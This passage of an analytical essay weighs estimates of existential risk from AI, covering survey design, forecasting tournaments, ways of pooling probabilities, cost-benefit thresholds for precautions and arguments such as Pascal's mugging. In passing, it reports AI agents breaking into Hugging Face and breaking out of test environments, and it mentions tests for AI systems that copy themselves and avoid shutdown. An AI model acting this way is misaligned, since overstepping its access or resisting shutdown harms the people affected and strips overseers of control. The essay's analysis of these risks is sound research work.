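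Forecasts of when AI will arrive can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098, as Portfolio reports. Occupations consist of tasks, so consistent answers would put the second date no later than the first, but it was 56 years later. In the 2023 survey the gap was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

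Some estimates depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat the number. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought there was a 50% chance that at least one of these would happen, and that either would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35%. Low estimates can also depend on an unstated condition. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimists probably expect governments to restrict AI, so it would be a mistake to cite their optimism as a reason not to restrict it.

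Respondents to opinion polls usually describe risk in words rather than numerical probabilities. In a September poll of 2,100 American adults for Politico, 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian summary, divides them into 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. "Moderate" may mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, so these answers are a better measure of worry than of probability.

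### Who answers and who does not

Only about 10% of the people whom AI Impacts invited in December 2024 replied. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had already objected to the previous survey's 15% response rate, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the invitation. The 10% who replied gave an average estimate of 18.3%. If the other 90% would have averaged 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 0.1 × 18.3 + 0.9 × 5, or about 6.3%. Nobody knows what the others think, and they may be just as worried. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less, are probably underrepresented.

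At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question as AI Impacts. The average answer was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to a small change in wording and two years of progress in AI. Selection affects the answers from the 2026 summit in the same way, since few people devote a career to a danger they consider negligible. The summit's median of 25% shows what leaders in the field believe, but is no guide to the views of experts in general.

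A person can also give a substantial probability without being preoccupied by the danger. Only 3% of the more than 4,000 AI researchers in another study named existential risk as their main concern. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider extinction a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

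The median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small increase in the share of respondents giving 10% or more, to just over half, was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. According to AI Impacts, that share was between a third and a half in 2023, depending on the question, and 51% in 2024.

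### No reference class, no theory and no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the estimates for a more basic reason than sampling or wording. They argue that extinction from AI has no reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, such as an insurer's records, that forecasters can use to estimate a probability. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these are little help in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

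A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can estimate how often one will happen because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments behave, and no comparably good theory exists for either.

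The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's own record. Someone who predicts elections well might deserve trust on other subjects, but Narayanan and Kapoor would not believe her if she announced that aliens were about to land. They also doubt that anyone can tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, before the more accurate forecaster had a 95% chance of being ahead.

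These enormous numbers depend on how the example is set up. The two forecasters predict different events, and most of those events are not rare. Suppose instead that someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were correct, the chance of none happening would be only 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the exaggeration would be fairly obvious. People can therefore test forecasters on rare events if they collect enough predictions. But the results would not necessarily carry over to AI, because there is still no reference class for it.

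Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some people take up forecasting because they worry about existential risk. In AI safety circles, they think, giving a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. All this is plausible, but other pressures push estimates down. Researchers whose salaries depend on AI have a reason to think it safe, and people who find it too dangerous may never enter the field. If an estimate of 10% can't be shown to be right, neither can one of 0.01%.

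They also argue that an uncertain forecaster has an incentive to report the high end of her range, because a common scoring rule heavily penalizes anyone who gave almost no chance to an event that then happens. But under that rule, she gets the best expected score by reporting her honest average. If she thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, that average is about 5%. This may look like the high end to someone who thinks in powers of ten, but it correctly expresses her uncertainty.

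Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such forecasts in public policy, where a government has to be able to explain to people why it is restricting their freedom. They don't object to the forecasts as research, or to private companies using them. Hinton grants much of what they say. In the interview where he called 10% reasonable, he also said "nobody knows how to estimate it".

### What a number is good for

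A government that refuses to discuss probabilities still has to decide what to do. Suppose a precaution would cost it $1 billion and remove 1% of the risk of a loss that it values at $1,000 trillion. The action threshold is then

p* = 1 billion / (0.01 × 1,000 trillion) = 1 in 10,000.

If the government accepts those figures and rejects the precaution because it isn't worth the money, it is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 10,000, even if no minister has mentioned a probability. But it could reject the precaution for other reasons, such as doubt that it would work, so nobody can infer a probability from the decision alone. When ministers state their estimate, other people can see which judgement the decision depends on and challenge it.

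Numbers also show where people disagree, as they did when Carlsmith and Soares gave probabilities for the same premises. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for the sources of disagreement among its 22 participants.

### Why sceptics and worriers disagree

Nine of the 11 sceptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters, and the other two were experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the 11 worried experts. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the worried participants lowered their estimates because politicians had begun to take notice of AI, not because the sceptics had persuaded them.

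According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the disagreement probably didn't come from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected powerful AI to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. The sceptics also thought that AI systems would develop lethal goals less often, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger.

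The two groups' estimates were surprisingly close when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. These estimates differ by a factor of less than 2, compared with more than 100 for this century. Some sceptics described their own low figures for this century as worryingly high.

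The sceptics based their forecasts on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each group relied on a different reference class, and evidence about AI alone cannot settle which is better. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the numbers come largely from beliefs people held beforehand, but it also shows that low estimates depend on such beliefs as much as high ones do.

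### How well each group predicted AI progress

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could compare 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with what had happened. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concludes that both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters more so.

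This counts against the lowest estimates of risk, since people who expect AI to improve slowly have less reason to worry about it this century. But the experts may have done better only because they tended to expect fast progress in general, which made them less accurate than the superforecasters on clean energy. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and most individuals did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

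The Institute also checked whether participants' accuracy was related to their views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results so far give no reason to prefer either side's estimate for 2100 based on its track record.

The 2026 panel's forecasts give a rough idea of how much the speed of AI progress should matter. The median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the superforecasters of 2022 had also raised their estimates fivefold, their median for extinction would have gone from 0.38% to about 1.9%, still far below the estimates of people at the 2026 summit. This is only an illustration, because the panel was forecasting catastrophe rather than extinction.

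### Pooling four estimates

Suppose that four equally well-informed people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, and that someone wants a single number from them. The obvious method is to add the four and divide by four, which gives about 15%. Another is to average the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen,

o = p / (1 − p),

so the four estimates become odds of about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1. Their geometric mean is the fourth root of their product:

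(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.033.

Converted back into a probability, this is about 3%. We now have two answers from the same four opinions, and they differ by a factor of five. The median of the four opinions, halfway between 1% and 10%, is a third answer, 5.5%.

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the four has the correct view and each is equally likely to be that one. The risk then has a one-in-four chance of being 50%, which contributes 12.5 of the mean's 15 percentage points. Changing the lowest estimate from 0.1% to one in a million barely changes the mean.

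Using the geometric mean assumes that the four people are estimating the same thing and that their errors multiply the odds, so an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Very low estimates have as much influence as very high ones. If the lowest fell to one in a million, the result would drop from about 3% to 0.6%. A single answer of zero would reduce the result to zero whatever the others believed, so a careless "impossible" can distort this average more than the other.

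The geometric mean has one attractive property. Suppose all four learn of an experimental result that triples the odds of catastrophe. With the geometric mean, they get the same answer whether they revise before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, they get about 35% if they pool first and about 26% if they revise first. To remove the difference, they would have to give more weight to whoever had considered the result likely beforehand.

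Neither method can correct a mistake that everyone shares. Pooling forecasts works when their errors differ and partly cancel out. On the tournament's short-term questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that pooling would help. Extinction is a much harder case because most forecasters have read the same few books and arguments. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median was 10%, and the answers varied far less than human researchers' did. The models had all learned from human writing, quite possibly including reports of these surveys, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

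The same choices affect headlines about surveys. In the December 2024 survey, as Hanania reports, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. The very high answers pull the mean up to about 18%, while the median is 10%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that for forecasts of dates, analysts must first fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Anyone who reports a pooled figure should therefore say which method produced it and how widely the individual answers varied.

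### What evidence could improve the estimates

Better surveys would remove some of the confusion cheaply. Researchers could ask separately about extinction and disempowerment, specify a date, and ask for one estimate with strong regulation and another without it. They could also randomly select a few hundred people who ignored the invitation and make a serious effort to get their answers, which would show how much the low response rate affects the results. Asking the same people every year would let researchers distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who was surveyed.

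The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered the questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Asking the same panel again would show how much events since then have changed informed opinion.

The 22 participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and the worried group said that they would be less worried if several more years passed without such a finding. But the participants' own forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap for a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Many of the other questions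 mattered to only one group. The worried participants most wanted to know whether alignment research was succeeding, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and about AI systems that seek power and do harm, so tests that cover only one group's questions will not persuade the other.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has said by then that AI with general human-level ability exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 results will show how well each group predicts AI over eight years. That will be a better basis for trust than the three years of results available so far, though 2030 is still a long way from 2100.

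Records of smaller accidents could eventually supply part of the missing reference class. The median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. If companies had to report every serious incident and how many times their systems had run, researchers could estimate how quickly incidents become rarer as they become more severe, much as astronomers do with asteroids. The comparison is imperfect because AI systems, unlike asteroids, may behave differently as they grow larger. The records would be most useful if they also included each system's capabilities and safeguards, so researchers could check whether the rate of severe incidents rises or falls as systems improve.

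## How confident one must be before acting

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the sceptics ended up giving a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried participants gave 20%. A government may not have to resolve this disagreement before acting, because either figure can justify a precaution that is cheap and effective enough.

### The basic rule

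A precaution is worth taking when

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the harm, r the share of the risk removed, L the loss and C the cost. It is the test that the homeowner's new wiring had to pass: p must exceed the action threshold, C / (r × L).

When lives are at risk, L needs a value in money. American government agencies value what economists call a statistical life at roughly $10 million. This figure comes from people's choices about small risks, not from the price at which anyone would sell their life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that economists either ask people what they would pay or study their behavior, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous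 work.

Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of a person's risk of being killed by AI. It is worth $10,000 to that person if the risk is 1%, and $100 if the risk is 0.01%. Across 330 million Americans, and spread over ten years, that is about $330 billion a year in the first case and $3.3 billion a year in the second. A person who thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller should therefore favour about a hundredth of the spending rather than none, provided the smaller sum can still buy something useful.

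The p in this calculation has to be the probability of death, so estimates that also count permanent disempowerment can't be used without adjustment. The $10 million figure also becomes unreliable for large risks, because people can't pay more than they have. At a p of 10%, the same precaution would be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

### Jones's estimate for a whole country

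In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to national spending, starting from the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity because of a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large, but no country spends anything close to 4% of GDP on reducing it.

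In Jones's model, AI poses a one-time risk of killing everyone, ten years from now. The baseline probability is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. A typical American's remaining life will then be worth about 120 times a year's consumption, after discounting. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 120, or 0.6 of a year's income. Jones also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, with each further dollar achieving less than the last.

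| Assumption | Best spending each year for the period of risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% of GDP |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | Nothing |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for these quantities, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, where the danger was very small or money did little to reduce it. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), he said that he can't give the exact figure but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

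In the baseline case of his model, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 0.3%. His approximation requires that the effectiveness of spending (5 in the baseline case) times the value of eliminating the removable risk exceed 1. That value is 60 × p years of income, where p is the risk, so 300 × p must exceed 1. A 1% risk is well above the threshold, but at 0.1%, each dollar would buy only about 30 cents' worth of safety.

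The effect of the spending is the least certain part of the argument, because nobody has data on how much safety a billion dollars buys. If spending worked only a fifth as well as Jones assumes, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk would be zero. But because so little has been tried, the first few projects might work far better than average and could be worth funding even at a 0.1% risk. His paper therefore makes a good case for spending much more than at present, but a weak one for any particular share of GDP.

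Giving up advanced AI altogether would be justified only by a much higher probability of immense harm, because people would also lose its benefits. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for very rapid economic growth. The answer is 33% for someone who gains as much satisfaction from each doubling of income as from the one before. For someone who soon has little use for more money, it falls to 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even that person should accept about 25%, since dying from AI is no worse for her than dying from cancer. The 25% figure assumes that extinction is no worse than eight billion separate deaths, which many people would deny.

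### Counting only people now alive

Some philosophers think extinction would be so terrible mainly because it would prevent the lives of all future generations. People who give great weight to such effects are called longtermists, and their argument can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't use this argument because it would support deep cuts to pensions and medical care to pay for permanently isolated underground colonies, which voters would not accept.

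Jones's main results give no weight to future generations. If he counts future people equal in number to those alive today, his baseline figure rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They use Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the combined risk is spread evenly over the decades, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

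They propose a package of measures against all three dangers, such as monitoring waterways and wastewater for new pathogens and funding research on AI safety. The package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. If it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 181,500 American lives on average. That benefit is worth $646 billion, using a cautious $7 million per life and discounting heavily because the benefit comes later. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if only those people are counted.

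Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 points is a judgement, which they defend mainly by saying that it is a low bar. If only living Americans are counted, the package would stop paying for itself below about 0.08 points, so this cautious version leaves little room for error. The AI measures leave far more. Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost up to $10 billion. They value a 0.1-point reduction in risk at $646 billion, so the $10 billion would be worth spending to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. If the danger from AI is 1% in the coming decade, the money would need to remove only about 1/650 of it.

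### The case for a low bar

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price thought this reckless. His *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He says the editors had no comparable group of experts behind them, and certainly not enough evidence to dismiss a danger of this size.

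His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets argued for hours that the cold might make the rubber seals fail. One NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had claimed to be aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

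Price thinks commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, would be a better standard for AI. He offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that could threaten humanity.

The *Challenger* comparison works well for precautions that require little sacrifice, as waiting for warmer weather would have for NASA. The airline comparison is weaker. Aviation is that safe partly because airlines found affordable ways to make it so, and people accept greater danger where no such ways exist. Road accidents, for example, kill about 1 in 8,000 Americans every year. It would also be impossible to show that the risk from an untried technology was below 1 in 10 million. Price's argument shows that a danger deserves attention and institutions to assess it, which is most of what he asks for. It doesn't show that developers must meet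 the airline standard before they go on.

Philosophers call the idea behind his argument inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they decide whether evidence is strong enough. They should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart patients to avoid missing a real one, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

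If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as admitting a healthy patient, a doctor should admit anyone whose chance of having one is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, even if she doesn't believe the patient is ill. Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner that scientists should only report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability is itself a decision that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey's advice is still sensible for AI. Forecasters should report the probability they believe, even when the stakes are high enough to justify acting on a low one. If a forecaster inflates her estimate to be on the safe side, people who then weigh the stakes themselves will count them twice.

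In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell tries to base the case for caution on very few assumptions. He holds that people will eventually build superintelligence, that there is at least a 1% chance of it within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that the danger calls for urgent research and precautions, without saying which ones.

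Chappell's 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that it kills anyone. If superintelligence had a one in ten chance of ending humanity, the risk over the five years would be 0.1%, which is below the threshold in Jones's baseline case. Chappell's minimal argument therefore supports research and cheap precautions but not a vast programme. One commenter rejected even that, arguing that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. This amounts to saying that r is zero. That claim was always too strong, and it is harder to defend now that developers can study agents that have broken out of their test environments.

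A confident argument that the risk is tiny may not be very reassuring either. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, cites Ord and colleagues' point that the chance of a mistake in such an argument may be far larger than the probability it arrives at. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really 5%. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 1 in 2,000.

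### Precaution against precautions

Under the precautionary principle, which comes mostly from environmental law, governments should not put off preventing serious or irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. They admit that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires.

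The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid both action and inaction. Regulators who hold back a new drug protect patients from its side effects but leave them with the disease. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. A ban on advanced AI would remove one danger, but it might also prevent cures or leave the technology to someone more careless. Even if states have the duty that Druzin and colleagues describe, they would still have to decide whether to fund research, license developers or stop them.

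Sunstein's objection applies as much at 10% as at one in a million, but it doesn't count against the basic rule as long as C includes the harm the precaution does. Suppose a restriction removes a tenth of the risk from AI but gives each person an extra 0.2% chance of dying from an illness that AI would have cured. At $10 million per life, that harm is worth $20,000 per person. If p is 1%, the benefit is only $10,000 per person, so the restriction isn't worth having. If p is 10%, the benefit is $100,000 and the restriction is clearly worth having. People disagree separately about how much harm a delay to AI would do.

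### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky devised and Bostrom developed, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow and use magic to give him an enormous reward. The man doesn't believe him but can't be certain that he is lying. However small a chance the man gives the story, the stranger can promise a reward so large that, multiplied by that chance, it is worth more than the contents of the wallet. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

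Some arguments about extinction multiply a tiny probability by vast stakes. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, quotes a blogger who allows a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then be worth an expected 10^28 lives. Thorstad answers that anyone can invent vast stakes. He imagines a future in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and gives it a probability below 10^−100. Most strong claims about the distant future must be extremely improbable, because so many contradict one another. People therefore need evidence before they give such a claim even a 1% probability.

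Chappell, one of those he criticized, replied that he was only explaining how expected value works, and that he too dismisses muggers by giving their stories a vanishingly small probability. He and Thorstad disagree about which claims deserve a probability of 1%. One claim they disagree about is that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for millions of years. The enormous figures depend on something like this, since a species that faces serious danger every century won't last long enough to have 10^52 descendants. Jones's calculation doesn't need this assumption, because he counts only people already alive.

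As Price says, the Pascal's mugging objection isn't relevant when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. It therefore fails against a risk of 1% to 10%, which is in the range of dangers that people insure against. The objection also depends on stakes that can grow without limit, but the number of people now alive is fixed.

But the decision whether to act depends on p × r, the chance that acting makes the difference, which can be tiny even if p is 10%. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 and the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the money saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. If a million people gave $1,000 each to raise that money, each donor would have only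 a 1 in 100 billion chance of making the difference.

Some thinkers would let people ignore chances that small. According to Thorstad, the Marquis de Condorcet suggested ignoring probabilities of around 1 in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently proposed about 1 in 2 quadrillion. On Borel's figure, each of the million donors could ignore the danger, but together they could not. A cutoff can thus give different answers for the donors singly and as a group, which is a serious fault in a rule for public policy.

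The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson goes further and defends fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than the certainty of a modest one. His argument starts with the certainty of saving one life. A 99.9% chance of saving a million lives is surely better. A slightly smaller chance of saving a million times as many is better still, and so on. After 20,000 such steps, the chance of success is about 2 in a billion. If each step is an improvement, and if "better than" carries over from one step to the next, then this gamble is better than certainly saving one life. Anyone who disagrees has to say which step is not an improvement, or give up the idea that "better than" carries over.

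Wilkinson shows that every way of rejecting the mugger's argument has implausible consequences. But most people will find it easier to believe that some step in the argument is wrong, even if they can't say which, than to accept that they should hand over their wallet. Wilkinson also doesn't establish how probable the mugger's story is, so Thorstad's demand for evidence still stands. A government doesn't need to resolve this dispute about tiny probabilities to decide how to respond to a danger with a probability of 1% to 10%.

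### Not knowing whether a measure helps

A measure against a real danger can still make things worse. Better methods for getting AI systems to follow instructions could prevent accidents, but they also make the systems more useful to a would-be dictator and more profitable, which speeds up development. In that case r might be negative.

Hilary Greaves calls the hard version of this problem complex cluelessness. Helping a stranger across the road will have countless unforeseeable effects, but there's no reason to expect them to be bad rather than good, so people can ignore them. With a policy on AI, there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other.

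Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth. On average r is 6% − 4%, or 2%, so the action threshold is five times as high as for a measure that certainly reduces the risk by a tenth. If the two outcomes are equally likely, no probability of catastrophe justifies the measure. The objection that a measure might backfire is just as strong when p is 10% as when it is 0.1%, because a higher p increases the expected damage from a measure that backfires as well as the expected benefit of one that works.

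Chappell thinks people can often do better than this. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, he replies to the philosophers Amanda Askell and Sven Neth, who argue that the effects of an action become harder to predict the further ahead one looks. Suppose a person gives some weight to the view that nobody can predict long-term effects, and some to the view that good government and avoiding nuclear war are likely to help. Chappell argues that the first view gives her no guidance, so the second determines what she should do. Anthony DiGiovanni objects in the comments that a clueless person may have no exact probabilities to average. If r could be anything between −5% and +9%, a small improvement to the measure only shifts the range to between −4% and +10%, and she still can't tell whether to go ahead.

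Chappell's reply therefore works only for someone willing to settle on a single estimate of r. But cluelessness is worst for ambitious measures that change who builds AI and how fast, and for effects centuries away. By contrast, closer monitoring of agents during tests seems unlikely to raise the risk, and it might have helped OpenAI notice the attack on Hugging Face much sooner.

### Rules for deep uncertainty

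Officials who can't agree on p can still work out the threshold above which a precaution is worth taking, and check whether they agree that p is above it. For a precaution that costs each person $2,000 and removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 0.2%. A minister who believes p is 1% and another who believes it is 10% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates are above the threshold.

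If credible estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the threshold for acting, one option is the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recommends the rule for AI, arguing that regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until the costs and benefits are easier to measure. The philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner defended the rule only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up to avoid it. Safety measures that require little sacrifice meet the last condition, but a permanent ban on advanced AI doesn't, because it could mean giving up a great deal. Taken literally, the rule also has trouble comparing policies that all leave extinction possible, since their worst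 outcomes are the same.

A more useful version judges each policy by the worst credible probability instead of the worst outcome. If credible estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, each person's expected loss, including the cost of the $2,000 precaution if taken, is as follows.

| | If p is 0.1% | If p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| With the precaution | $11,000 | $902,000 |

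The rule recommends the precaution, based on the figures in the right-hand column. A rule that minimises regret, meaning the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight, also recommends it, because a needless precaution wastes $1,000 while a missing one costs $98,000. A compromise associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. It recommends the precaution if the pessimistic estimate gets more than about 1% of the weight.

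All three rules depend on who decides which estimates are credible. The pessimistic estimate has so much influence that somebody could change the decision just by proposing a more frightening one. A frightening estimate can also count against the precaution. If it is also credible that the precaution raises the risk by a twentieth, its expected loss at 10% becomes $1,052,000, and judging by the worst case now means rejecting it. These rules suit precautions that are cheap and unlikely to backfire. For expensive or dangerous ones, they mostly replace the argument about probabilities with one about which scenarios should be considered.

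### When waiting is better

Uncertainty can also be a reason for developers to hold back a new system until they understand it, or for a government to hold back a restriction until it knows whether the danger is real. Jones mentions work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. By the same logic, there can be a reason to delay a precaution that would be hard to undo.

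Suppose a restriction costs each person $5,000, can't be reversed, and removes a tenth of the risk. The risk is equally likely to be 5% or 0.01%, and a year of testing will show which. If the government acts now, the average benefit is about $25,050 and the net gain $20,050. If it waits, it pays only when the danger turns out to be real. The net gain is then

$22,500 − $25,000 × w,

where w is the share of the risk that falls within the year of waiting. Waiting is better if w is below about 10%. If a fifth of the danger falls within that year, the government should act at once, although it may well be wasting the money.

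Waiting for more evidence helps only if the evidence arrives before the harm and the government can still act on it. Neither is certain with AI, since rapid self-improvement could leave people too little time to respond, and gradual disempowerment could leave them too little power. But a restriction that created a powerful new agency might be very hard to repeal, even if later tests showed the danger was small.

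Some precautions also produce evidence about how large the risk is. A law requiring developers to report serious incidents and let outsiders test their systems would cost little whether the risk in the example was 5% or 0.01%, and the reports might show which it was.

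## Whether governments and companies should slow AI development

Requiring developers to report incidents would hardly delay them. Slowing them on purpose would mean losing much more income, and perhaps lives, so it needs a stronger argument. Some people want development to stop, and others want the leading developers to slow down together. A third group would leave the pace alone and strengthen society's defences, while a fourth wants development to go as fast as possible.

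### Four positions

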